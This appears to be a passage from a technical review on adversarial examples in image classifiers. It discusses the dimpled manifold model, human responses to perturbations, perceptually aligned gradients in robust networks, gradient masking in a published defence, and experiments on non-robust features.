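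Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was weak and varied widely across participants and images. They attributed much of it to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, made easier by the short list of answer options. When they controlled for the choice of images, the answer options and other details of the design, agreement fell to near chance.

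Many of the images in these experiments were synthetic patterns or had obvious alterations, so the dispute has little bearing on faint perturbations of photographs. But it does show that a short list of possible answers can easily make people appear to recognise something. An experiment on faint perturbations therefore needs a comparison in which the answer choices cannot help people guess correctly.

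### Perturbations against robust models change people's answers

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, directly measured how perturbations affect people's answers. They showed 119 participants photographs for 0.2 seconds each and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. They had altered the photographs with PGD, using either an ordinary ResNet-50 or one of three robust versions, and the perturbations had L2 lengths of up to 30.

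A perturbation of length 30 changes the typical pixel value by about 20 steps. This length is about three times the one that people noticed half the time in Laidlaw's test, so participants could probably see that something was odd. Random perturbations of this length are probably noticeable too, but according to the supplement to the paper, which *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites, they do not affect people's judgements.

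Perturbations made with the ordinary network had only a weak effect on people's answers and did not shift them towards the target category. Those made with a network trained to resist perturbations of length 3 changed about 90% of answers. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The results were similar for viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, so the effect does not depend on a brief glimpse.

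Gaziv and colleagues also blended each photograph with a real picture of the target class, limiting the change to the same length. Since two ImageNet pictures are typically 130 apart, a length of 30 is a blend of about 23%. These blends did not make people choose the target more often. The robust network's perturbations must therefore add what people look for much more efficiently than blending does.

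These results fit what the dimpled manifold model predicts if adversarial training deepens the dimples, but Gaziv and colleagues did not measure how much of each perturbation lay on the manifold. The effect on people also did not keep growing as the training got stronger. Perturbations of a given length changed fewer of people's answers when they were made with networks trained at a length of 10 than with networks trained at 3. Deeper dimples alone do not explain why the effect peaks.

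### Faint perturbations from ordinary models

The task made any faint content in the ordinary network's perturbations hard to detect, because a clear picture of a dog is strong evidence for "dog". The perturbations' weak effect therefore gives only limited support to the view that they contain nothing but noise. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, avoided this problem by showing people two altered versions of the same photograph together, with no time limit.

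In their most informative experiment, an attack pushed one version of a photograph towards, say, "cat" and another towards "truck", though the photograph showed neither. Participants had to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. The original object cannot favour either version. A general difference in sharpness or distortion cannot produce the result either, because the preferred version has to change with the question.

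With an L∞ limit of 2/255, the 389 participants chose the version perturbed toward the named class on 52% of trials. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%. If both followed the perturbation on some trials and guessed on the rest, people followed it on about 4% of trials and the network on 71%.

The effect is tiny but unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared at the same limit in two other experiments with about 390 participants each, and grew with the size of the perturbation. In the cat-or-truck experiment, people chose the intended version about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

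Another experiment compared each perturbation with its mirror image, added to the same photograph. Mirroring leaves every norm of the perturbation unchanged but breaks its match with the photograph. When asked which version looked more like the target class, people still preferred the one with the unmirrored perturbation. They also found that version more distorted, but a control experiment indicated that distortion did not drive their choices.

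An earlier test in the same paper is harder to interpret. Thirty-eight participants saw each picture for about 0.06 seconds, followed by a flickering mask. The perturbations had a much larger limit of 32. The participants' error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the same perturbations turned upside down. The perturbations may have caused some of these errors by covering important parts of the object, as Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge.

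The pairwise results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. On the 256 by 256 images in the cat-or-truck experiment, an L∞ limit of 16 allows an L2 length of up to about 28, close to Gaziv's 30. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed such images one at a time and asked what they contained, people made few errors. Perturbations of this size from ordinary networks rarely change what people say a picture shows, but they can influence which of two versions of it people choose.

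### What the small effect means for the dimpled manifold model

If perturbations aimed at "cat" and at "truck" were both featureless static, people would choose at random. The 52% figure is therefore evidence against the assumption that a perturbation points in a random direction perpendicular to the manifold. It is consistent with the geometry itself, which allows an off-manifold perturbation to contain recognisable features.

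It is unclear how far the result applies to ordinary attacks. Veerabadran and colleagues made their perturbations using six networks at once, and required the perturbations to keep working when the picture was rotated, resized or shifted. Noise from one network's starting weights would do little to fool the other five, and patterns that depend on exact pixel positions would not survive the shifts. Both requirements favour content that networks share. A perturbation made for a single network, like those that Shamir and colleagues studied, could influence people even less.

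The network's architecture also made a difference. In another experiment, participants chose between perturbations from convolutional networks and from vision transformers, both aimed at the same class with a limit of 16. They reliably preferred the transformers' perturbations, which contained more edges, often aligned with edges in the photograph. The difference in edge count predicted their choices only weakly, with a correlation of 0.16. Since both kinds of network had learned from the same photographs, the manifold alone cannot explain why one kind produced more visible structure.

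A defender of the model could reply that people respond only to the small on-manifold part of each perturbation. In Shamir's ImageNet measurements, this part made up about 3.3% of the perturbation's squared length, or about 18% of its length. An L∞ limit of 2 allows a total length of about 3.5, so the on-manifold part would be about 0.6 long. Such a natural but very faint change might explain why the effect on people is so weak.

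Researchers could test this reply by running the cat-or-truck experiment with the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of each perturbation shown in separate trials, scaled to the same length. The artificial images of Kindermans and Staats would suit this test because their tangent directions are known exactly. If the off-manifold parts alone still drew people towards the intended answer, the small on-manifold part could not be the whole explanation.

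## Why perturbations against robust models look like objects

Tsipras and Kaur found that a large attack on an ordinary network makes a photograph look grainy, while the same attack on a robust network gives it features of another class. The difference must therefore come from the networks. This property of robust models is usually called perceptually aligned gradients.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that researchers use this term for more than one observation. A single input gradient may highlight the parts of a picture that matter to people, or many gradient steps may produce an image of an object of the target class. Most of the evidence for either is pictures that readers must judge for themselves, but the experiments on people described earlier confirm that perturbations against robust models can change what viewers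 report seeing.

### Which networks have aligned gradients

Tsipras and colleagues displayed input gradients after only clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest. In adversarially trained networks, the gradients followed edges and other visible features, while in ordinary networks they had no coherent pattern. They also blended an original photograph in steps with the result of a large attack on a robust model, and the intermediate images formed a plausible transition from one class to the other.

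They suggest that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to small pixel changes that people also ignore, so it relies on features closer to the ones people use. This would explain why the perturbations no longer look like noise, without involving the image manifold.

Kaur and colleagues asked whether the effect depends on adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which makes a network robust by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the input:

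$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

Each entry of the noise $\varepsilon$ is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the underlying network $f$ learns from noisy pictures too. The ImageNet network used $\sigma = 0.5$, which gives the noise on a 224 by 224 colour picture a length of about 194, more than the typical distance between two photographs.

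PGD on the smoothed network, with an L2 limit of 40, also produced features of the target class. At $\sigma = 1$ it tended to produce one coherent object, while at $\sigma = 0.25$ it scattered parts of the object across the image. Images generated from a blurry random start often lacked overall coherence. For example, one "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes.

Very little adversarial training is enough to make perturbations look like objects. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks against L∞ perturbations of different sizes and measured each network's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

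| Limit in training | Unaltered images | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The network trained on perturbations of up to 1/255 was as accurate as the ordinary one, but it had almost no protection against perturbations of 8/255, the usual test size. Its gradients still followed the objects in the pictures, and attacks limited to 32/255 turned images of cats into images of dogs and images of trucks into images of cars.

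A localisation test on photographs of birds gives some numerical support. Aggarwal and colleagues used heat maps of a network's internal activity to draw a box around each bird, and counted the box as correct if it overlapped enough with the true one. An ordinary network was correct on 60% of the photographs, while three adversarially trained networks, from the weakest training to the strongest, were correct on 78%, 75% and 70%. This suggests that even weak adversarial training can focus a network on the object, although the heat maps are not input gradients.

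### The deeper-dimples explanation

Shamir and colleagues attribute aligned gradients to the shape of the boundary. They argue that training on adversarial examples hardly affects the clinging phase, because these examples lie close to the image manifold. The boundary then has to bend past the perturbed images as well as the originals, which makes the dimples deeper. The distance to the boundary grows off the manifold but barely changes along it. The gradient therefore tilts towards the manifold, and the perturbation takes on "some semblance" of the target class.

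The numbers from their CIFAR-10 experiment show how large the tilt could be. The ratio $R$ of the perturbation's length to the length of its on-manifold part was 5.59, so 3.2% of the squared length was on-manifold. If adversarial training cut the off-manifold part of the gradient to a tenth and left the on-manifold part alone, the share would become

$$\frac{1}{1 + (5.59^2 - 1)/100} \approx 77\%.$$

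This is only an illustration, because Shamir and colleagues did not measure $R$ for a robust model. To test the explanation, one would measure both parts of the gradient in otherwise identical networks with and without adversarial training, using the same tangent spaces. If the explanation is right, adversarial training should shrink the off-manifold part much more than the on-manifold part.

We can also work out how robust such a network would have to be. If $D$ is the distance to the boundary and $D_{\text{on}}$ the distance along the manifold, the linear approximation used earlier for restricted attacks gives the on-manifold share of the gradient $g$ as

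$$\frac{\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2} = \left(\frac{D}{D_{\text{on}}}\right)^2.$$

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, $D$ was 0.3 and the linear estimate of $D_{\text{on}}$ was 1.68. If $D_{\text{on}}$ stayed the same, the boundary would have to be about 1.5 away for the share to be 77%.

Adversarially trained networks usually fall short of that. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 perturbations of length 0.5. Perturbations of length 1 cut its accuracy from 87% to 19%, so the boundary was less than 1 away for about two thirds of the images. If the on-manifold distance was still 1.68, the on-manifold share for those images was at most 36%. Even so, the on-manifold part could be more than half as long as the whole perturbation, and quite visible.

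The same calculation shows that Aggarwal's weakly trained network is compatible with the explanation. The attack at 4/255 changed 57% of its answers from right to wrong, and a perturbation within this limit has a length of at most 0.87. The on-manifold share for those images could therefore be as high as 27%, compared with 4.2% for a random direction. Both estimates use the on-manifold distance from a different network, so they show only that the results are compatible with the explanation.

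A deeper dimple tilts the gradient only in some places. In the earlier wave example with two points 5 apart, the input gradient at each point stays exactly perpendicular to the sheet, however deep the dimple becomes. But once the dimple is 2 deep, the nearest part of the boundary is its side rather than its bottom. The shortest perturbation is then about 1.9 long, with 44% of its squared length along the sheet. PGD could therefore find a recognisable perturbation at a training image even where a single gradient looks like noise. Test images more often lie above the side of a dimple, where the gradient itself tilts.

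Randomised smoothing is harder to explain this way. Shamir and colleagues expect that training on random noise also deepens the dimples, since most of the noise is off-manifold. This could explain Kaur's result, because the underlying network was trained on noisy images. But in the simple dimple formula, $s\,(v-h(u))$, averaging over noise flattens the wave $h$ and leaves the steepness $s$ unchanged, which reduces the tilt and brings the gradient closer to perpendicular.

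In practice, as Srinivas and colleagues note, averaging gradients over noisy copies of a picture tends to make the gradients look sharper. This is probably because real images have thousands of off-manifold directions, while the formula has only one. If the off-manifold part of the gradient points in a different direction at each noisy copy, averaging cancels it and leaves the part that the copies share. This can happen without the dimples changing depth.

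### Sensitivity on and off the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues made almost exactly the comparison needed to test the deeper-dimples explanation, although they don't mention the dimpled manifold model. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to different degrees of robustness and used an autoencoder to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. They then added random noise of a fixed length, either along the tangent space or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the network's output changed.

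In ordinary networks, off-manifold noise changed the output more than on-manifold noise of the same length. As training put more weight on robustness, the effect of off-manifold noise fell steadily, while that of on-manifold noise stayed roughly constant. At higher weights, the on-manifold effect fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. The pattern was the same for adversarial training, randomised smoothing and a direct penalty on the length of the gradient.

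The middle stage matches what Shamir and colleagues predicted. The starting point also agrees with their CIFAR-10 ratio, which was slightly above the value for random directions. If a step off the manifold has more effect than a step of the same length along it, the on-manifold share of the gradient must be below the 4.2% expected by chance.

The crossing of the two curves is a weaker result than it appears, because a robust network can be less sensitive off the manifold than on it in this test and still have a mostly off-manifold gradient. There are 23 times as many directions perpendicular to the estimated manifold as along it, so when steps of equal length have equal effects, 4.2% of the gradient's squared length is on-manifold. For that share to reach half, on-manifold noise would have to change the output $\sqrt{23}$, or about 4.8, times as much as off-manifold noise.

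### What dimples add to off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues explain aligned gradients by off-manifold robustness, meaning that a network reacts less to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Their central theorem connects this to the direction of the gradient. For very small noise $u$ with off-manifold part $u_{\text{off}}$,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

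The proof is short. Near $x$, the score changes by $g^\top u$, and the average square of this change is the variance of the noise times $\|g\|^2$. Using only the off-manifold noise replaces $\|g\|^2$ with $\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. Both sides of the theorem therefore measure the same property of the network, and we still need to explain why robust training reduces off-manifold sensitivity in particular.

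Their main argument for this is that off-manifold sensitivity costs nothing to remove. A penalty on the gradient's length splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss on the images} + \lambda\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \lambda\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2.$$

To tell a cat from a dog, the score has to change somewhere between them on the manifold, so reducing $g_{\text{on}}$ eventually conflicts with fitting the labels. The images put no such limit on $g_{\text{off}}$. Training can therefore shrink $g_{\text{off}}$ first and has to lose accuracy only when it starts to shrink $g_{\text{on}}$, and the measurements show this order. Similarly, weight decay removed the leftover starting weights in Melamed's networks because those weights had no effect on the training images. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for deep networks.

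In the formula $f = s\,(v - h(u))$, this account is equivalent to saying that the dimples get deeper. If robust training cuts the steepness $s$ to a tenth while the scores of natural images, $-s\,h(u)$, stay the same, the dimples must become ten times as deep. As $s$ approaches zero, they become so deep that the boundary consists of vertical walls.

The argument from the penalty does not require the boundary to lie close to the manifold or to have any particular shape, so dimples add little to the explanation of why gradients become aligned. The dimpled manifold model does explain why ordinary training would produce a steep off-manifold slope, which Srinivas and colleagues assume. The model also predicts that adversarial training gives the boundary sharper turns, but Paiton measured the boundary and found it flatter.

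Srinivas and colleagues also address which on-manifold changes the gradient should highlight, which geometry alone doesn't determine. Moving a cloud behind an aeroplane can be an on-manifold change, but it shouldn't affect the classifier's answer. They call the parts of an image that carry information about the label the "signal" and the rest the "distractor", and prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier is zero on the distractor. To test this, they added a distractor, the letter "A", above or below each MNIST digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made the difference much larger.

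They then used a diffusion model to estimate the direction in which each picture becomes more probable, and measured how visually similar this direction was to the network's gradient. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish weak robustness, an intermediate range where networks are accurate and their gradients align with this direction, and excessive robustness, where networks stop reacting to meaningful changes.

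The peak may explain why Gaziv's perturbations swayed people less when they came from the most strongly trained networks, since a network that has become insensitive to on-manifold changes would also be a poorer guide to drawing an object.

Srinivas and colleagues go further and propose that gradients align with human perception if and only if they lie on the signal manifold. If the signal manifold is part of the data manifold, the "only if" conflicts with Kindermans and Staats's results on artificial drawings, where perturbations against the noise-trained network had meaningful structure even though their off-manifold part caused most of their effect.

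### Training a network to have aligned gradients

Ganz and colleagues reversed the question and asked whether aligned gradients make a network robust. They trained networks on unaltered pictures only, but added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{t}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\, g_t(x)\big)\Big).$$

Here $f_t$ is the score of class $t$, and $g_t(x)$ is a direction chosen in advance that should make the picture look more like that class. The penalty depends on the angle between $g_t(x)$ and the gradient of $f_t$. It does not depend on the gradient's length.

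They tried four choices of $g_t(x)$. Three point from the picture towards a representative of the class: one arbitrary training picture, the average of all training pictures in the class, or the most similar picture from a limited set. The fourth comes from a diffusion model and is the direction that makes the picture more probable as a member of the class, minus the direction that makes it more probable as a picture of any kind.

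The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training | Unaltered images | L2, length 0.5 | L∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Towards one picture | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Towards the most similar picture | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
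| Diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

All four versions of the penalty made the network much more robust but lowered its ordinary accuracy by 12 to 15 points. Against perturbations of L2 length 1, the version based on the diffusion model kept 30% accuracy, compared with 19% for L2 adversarial training at 0.5. Increasing $\lambda$ strengthened both the alignment and the robustness. Adding the penalty to existing forms of adversarial training also raised accuracy under attack by about 1 to 5 points.

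The relation between distances and shares suggests why the penalty works. If the on-manifold distance stays the same, raising the on-manifold share of the gradient moves the boundary further away. Ordinary networks are vulnerable because they have a steep slope in directions that have little to do with the classes, and the penalty discourages such a slope at every training picture.

The directions in the penalty are not strictly on-manifold, however. The line from a cat to a particular picture of a ship can be largely perpendicular to the manifold at the cat, as in the earlier example of opposite points on a circle. The version with class averages shows what the penalty asks for instead. If $m_t$ is the average picture of class $t$, the direction $m_t - x$ is exactly the gradient of

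$$-\tfrac12\|x-m_t\|^2.$$

A classifier with these scores chooses the class whose average picture is nearest, so its boundaries lie midway between the averages. Near the training pictures, the penalty therefore pushes the network towards a boundary between two separate clusters, as in the drawing that Shamir and colleagues rejected. They rejected it as a description of ordinary networks, so this doesn't contradict them. But it means that a network can acquire recognisable gradients by learning differences between whole pictures, and those gradients need not follow the tangent directions of a manifold.

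Ganz and colleagues cite the dimpled manifold model in describing a small experiment on two-dimensional data. An ordinary two-layer network learned a boundary that stayed close to the data, with dimples around the points, and a PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. When training included a penalty that made the gradients point towards the nearest example of the other class, the same kind of network learned a boundary much further from the data and kept 75.5% accuracy under attack. Both networks classified every unaltered test point correctly, so the training objective determined which boundary the network learned.

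### The size of a class region

Salvatore and colleagues connect robustness and recognisable content to a different geometric property. To measure how many dimensions their noise-based samples of a class region spread over, they used the participation ratio,

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the images along their principal components. The ratio is 1 if the images vary in only one direction and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction of a CIFAR-10 image.

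Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robustness rose, from about 3,060 for an ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones. That is still far above the dimension of natural images, which is about 10. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

Recognisable pictures appeared only where the dimension was low. In a network with 71% accuracy under L∞ attacks of 8/255, they came from the classes horse (dimension 140), dog (133) and deer (80). A network with 60% accuracy produced recognisable dogs and horses, with dimensions of around 300. In a network with 43% accuracy, the class dimensions ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000, and all the pictures looked like noise.

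Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become robust unless the dimension of their class regions falls to that of human concepts. A simple case counts against this general claim. If a flat boundary cuts the cube of all images in half, the images in each half vary about equally in every direction except the one perpendicular to the boundary. The dimension of each half, measured by participation ratio, is about 3,071.6, whichever way the boundary faces. A dimension near the maximum therefore doesn't explain fragility, because a flat boundary halfway between two well-separated classes would give as high a dimension as one lying against the image manifold, even though only the first could resist large perturbations.

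The low participation ratios also need careful interpretation, because the ratio is very sensitive to the strongest direction of variation. Suppose the final pictures were still uniform noise but also differed in overall brightness, with a standard deviation of about 19 steps of the 8-bit scale. That extra direction would lower the ratio from 3,072 to about 250, but the region would not have only 250 dimensions, because the pictures would still vary in every other direction. Salvatore and colleagues found a broad range of variances in the robust networks, so one direction cannot be the whole cause of the low ratios. A second estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, also fell with robustness.

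They also found less similarity between the samples and natural images than the recognisable dogs suggest. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples varied overlapped with those of natural images only slightly more than chance. If robust gradients lay mostly on the image manifold, one might expect a larger overlap, although the search's starting noise probably hides some of the similarity.

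The starting image also affects whether the result is recognisable. Aggarwal's network had only 4.5% accuracy at 8/255, but attacks that started from a photograph of a cat produced a recognisable dog. Salvatore's network had 43% accuracy, but produced only noise when the search started from noise and stopped as soon as the network was confident. A photograph already contains an object with edges that the attack can reshape, and a large size limit lets the attack continue long after the network's answer has changed. Recognisable perturbations of photographs therefore don't require class regions of low dimension.

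Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to have "a pretty light impact on the high dimensional decision boundary" and to affect mainly the slope near each image. But its effect far from the manifold seems to be more than a local deepening of dimples. For the lowest-dimensional class regions, noise had to move a distance of about 24 before an adversarially trained network became confident, but very little before an ordinary network did.

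But some of the increase comes from requiring 90% confidence. Robust networks are typically only 60 to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, so many real photographs of a class lie outside the region that Salvatore and colleagues measured. Repeating the search with the decision boundary as the goal would show how far the boundary had moved.

### Readable perturbations without robustness

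A network can have adversarial perturbations that make sense to people without being robust, although robust networks often have them. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed that a model whose perturbations typically make sense to people will also be robust. The clearest counterexample is the defence they built in that paper without adversarial training.

Their network receives each CIFAR-10 picture at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, stacked as extra colour channels. Each copy also gets random noise and small random changes in position, contrast and colour. Several layers of the network make predictions, which a rule called CrossMax combines. For each class, the rule uses one of the higher scores but not the highest, so that an attacker cannot succeed by fooling a single layer.

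Attacks on this network produced recognisable features of the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that it reached 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with an L∞ limit of 8/255, close to or above the best adversarially trained networks.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that most of this robustness came from gradient masking. This means that the gradients no longer point usefully towards nearby adversarial examples, so gradient attacks fail even though such examples exist. In this defence, the random changes made the loss jump from one evaluation to the next, and CrossMax made it even harder for an attack to find a consistent direction.

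One of their checks tests whether the attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist. They retrained the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have one nearby, then ran the attack from the original evaluation. It found one for only 60% of the pictures, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence that the defence worked.

They then built a stronger attack from known techniques. With the publicly released code, the CIFAR-10 network had 62% accuracy under AutoAttack. A 500-step PGD attack lowered this to 54%. Accuracy fell to 33% when they computed the perturbations on a copy of the network that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, and to 28% when they also averaged each gradient over several random versions of the input. More steps, more averaging and a different loss function reduced it to 11%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%.

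These are corrected figures. Fort discovered that an error in the first version of the evaluation had allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit. Zhang and colleagues also mention ME-Net, an earlier defence with interpretable gradients that turned out to have little robustness.

Some of the perturbations in the successful attacks were still interpretable, including one that made the network classify a cat as a dog, while others had no obvious meaning. An L∞ perturbation of size 8/255 can therefore look like the target class and also fool the network easily.

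Another experiment by Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggests that recognisable content can come from how a perturbation is built. They attacked ordinary pretrained classifiers, but built each perturbation as a sum of patterns at several resolutions. The perturbations became recognisable even though the networks were unchanged.

Summing gradients over blocks of pixels explains much of this. Each value in a 4 by 4 pattern controls a block of 64 pixels in a 32 by 32 picture, so its gradient is the sum of those 64 pixels' gradients. If each pixel's gradient is a small part shared by the whole block plus a random part unrelated to its neighbours, summing multiplies the shared part by 64 but the typical size of the random part by only 8. A coarse outline that was too faint to see in the noise becomes eight times as strong relative to it.

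Their defended network has a similar step built into its input, because part of its gradient passes through the low-resolution copies. This favours smooth patterns whether or not the decision boundary is far from the picture. A gradient that follows an object's outline could therefore reflect how the network receives its input more than the shape of its boundary.

The relation between distances and shares leads to the same conclusion for gradients that lie on the manifold. Their share is 100%, so the distance to the boundary equals the on-manifold distance, which can itself be short. If a network makes many ordinary mistakes close to a photograph, an attacker can reach one with a small, entirely natural-looking change.

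## Retraining on mislabelled adversarial images

A perturbation that looks like static to people may still contain information about its target class. One way to test this is to train a new network on perturbed images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues did this with labels that look wrong to people, and the new network still learned to classify ordinary photographs.

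### A training set with wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier. They then chose a target class for each training image and perturbed the image slightly so that the classifier assigned it to that class. On CIFAR-10, they limited the perturbation's L2 norm to 0.5. They replaced each image's label with its target class, trained a new network on these images alone, and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

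The experiment used two kinds of target labels. With random targets, every class is equally likely, so what people see in a picture doesn't help predict its label. With fixed targets, each class always has the same target. If every dog is labelled "frog", for instance, a network that learned from the visible dogs would call real dogs frogs and score close to 0%.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
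|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Non-robust features

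Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on real data but that small perturbations can reverse. For two classes with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. It is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0,$$

and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation of each image. A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust.

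On this view, an attack towards "frog" adds the non-robust features of frogs to an image of a dog. The new network learns to associate these features with the label "frog", and the association also holds for real frogs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, contrast this with a classifier that relies on a quirk unrelated to natural images. A new network trained on that classifier's adversarial examples would learn the quirk and fail on real photographs.

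Robust features can also contribute when the targets are random, as Gabriel Goh pointed out in a comment on the paper. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can change it by 0.1. The table gives the average product of label and feature in the new training set, and adds a weaker feature that the same attack can reverse.

| Feature value for cats and dogs | Random targets | Fixed targets |
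|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 (robust) | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 0.05 and −0.05 (non-robust) | 0.1 | 0.05 |

With random targets, the new network learns the right association from both features. With fixed targets, it learns the right association only from the non-robust feature, and the opposite from the robust one. This probably explains much of the gap between the two accuracies, and makes the fixed-target result the stronger evidence for non-robust features.

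*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports such features in medical images, outside the usual benchmarks, and describes them as noise-like when isolated. *Natural Jammers* (2026) studies unaltered test images that robust models classify better than ordinary models do, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead ordinary models without any attack. It also cites a 2023 objection that non-robust features are shortcuts, useful only when networks learn from labels.

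The definition of a non-robust feature doesn't require it to look like noise. If pictures of one class were on average very slightly brighter than those of another, brightness would be a non-robust feature, and the perturbation would brighten or darken the whole image evenly.

Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful non-robust feature also depends on more than the images. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. The upright wall and the dimpled classifier from the section on the model's claims are such a pair, since a short step off the sheet reverses only the dimpled classifier's decision. By this definition, a classifier with shallow dimples is itself a useful non-robust feature.

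### The geometric explanation in four stages

Shamir and colleagues find it unclear what makes some features more robust than others, and offer what they call a simpler geometrical interpretation. They reduce the experiment to two classes, cats and guacamole, with images of each class perturbed to be classified as the other. The table follows their drawing and measures heights from the sheet of natural images. Points above the decision boundary are classified as "cat".

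| Stage | Where the cats are | Where the guacamole is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundary of the original network | $-\epsilon$ | $+\epsilon$ |
| 2. Images after the attack | $-2\epsilon$ | $+2\epsilon$ |
| 3. Labels of the shifted images | guacamole | cat |
| 4. Boundary of the new network | $-\epsilon$ | $+\epsilon$ |

After the attack, the shifted images form a warped sheet. In the clinging phase, the new network's boundary settles on this sheet. In the dimpling phase, it bends back by $\epsilon$ so that each image lies on the side matching its new label. This boundary nearly matches the original network's, so unaltered cat images again lie on the "cat" side.

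Shamir and colleagues say this does not necessarily contradict the feature-based account. In an appendix, they associate off-manifold directions with non-robust features and on-manifold directions with the robust features people notice.

### Does the geometry predict the result?

A flat boundary along the original sheet would be easier for the new network to learn than the bent one in stage 4. All the images labelled "cat" are now $2\epsilon$ above the sheet and all those labelled "guacamole" are $2\epsilon$ below it, so the flat boundary separates them and leaves twice as much room on each side as the bent one. According to the hammer-blow argument, nothing would move the network's boundary away from this flat one, since the blows stop once every example is on its correct side.

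If the new network learned this flat boundary, every unaltered image would lie exactly on it, and the network would classify these images no better than chance. If it also used position along the sheet, it would do even worse, because the visible content of every training image is paired with the wrong label.

Random targets do not help. The attack minimises the loss for the target, so even an image of a cat whose target is "cat" moves further up. Images labelled "cat" are then above the sheet everywhere and the others below it, so the same flat boundary separates them. Yet the real networks did better with random targets than with fixed ones.

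With ten classes, the shifts no longer come in opposite pairs. If each pair of classes has its own "up" direction, the new network can learn to label images shifted in one direction "frog" and images shifted in another "ship", but an unaltered photograph has not been shifted in either direction.

These problems have a common cause. If natural images lie exactly on a flat sheet, their height above it is always zero, so learning how height relates to the label doesn't help a network classify them. The explanation therefore requires directions that are nearly off-manifold at the perturbed image but along which natural images still differ. These can come from the sheet's curvature or from small variations that an estimated manifold leaves out. But if position along such a direction predicts the label on natural images, and a small step along it reverses the prediction, the direction is a non-robust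 feature. The geometric explanation then depends on the non-robust features explanation it was meant to simplify.

It is easier to see why a differently initialised network would use the same perpendicular directions. The perturbed images vary along the original network's directions, and this variation correlates with the labels, so the new network can learn the directions from its training data without starting from the same weights.

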